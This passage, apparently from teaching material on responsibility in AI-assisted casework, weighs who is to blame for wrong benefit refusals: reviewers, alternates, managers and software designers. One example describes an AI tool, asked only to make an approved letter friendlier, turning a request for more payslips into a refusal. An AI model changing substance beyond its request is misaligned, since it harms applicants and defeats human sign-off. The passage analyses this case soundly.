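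The eight invented cases in *Wadsworth* were strong evidence that nobody had checked, whereas one wrong refusal out of 70 letters is not. If a lawyer had looked up all eight, with an 80 percent chance of spotting each one independently, the chance of missing every one would have been 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000. Looking up a case is also much easier than working out someone's monthly income.

The answer in the second row depends a lot on what A did after her warning. If she told the manager at noon that she couldn't read any more letters properly, and the manager told her to clear the queue, the manager made the decision. It would have been better still for A to leave the last 50 letters unsigned and have the manager decide in writing what to do with them. If she gave her warning in March and then approved everything without comment until October, the manager could reasonably have believed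 that things had improved. Her warning still counts, but she should have repeated it.

B's case assumes that she had agreed in January to be the alternate in general, but had no way of knowing that A was ill and that today's letters were therefore hers. If the queue had shown her name and sent her an alert at ten o'clock, and she had ignored both, her case would move from the third row to something like the first.

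When text changes after sign-off, a person usually caused the change. For example, a clerk might ask an AI tool to make an approved letter friendlier, and the tool might turn a request for more payslips into a refusal. The clerk deserves some criticism if she knew that approved letters were final. If the software showed her an "improve text" button on every approved letter, whoever put it there deserves more criticism than she does.

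In the last row, if the software recorded no name, it would be unfair to hold whoever was on shift responsible. If no one opened the letter, each of the ten caseworkers can say it was someone else's to review, but the manager can't, because assigning the letters was her job.
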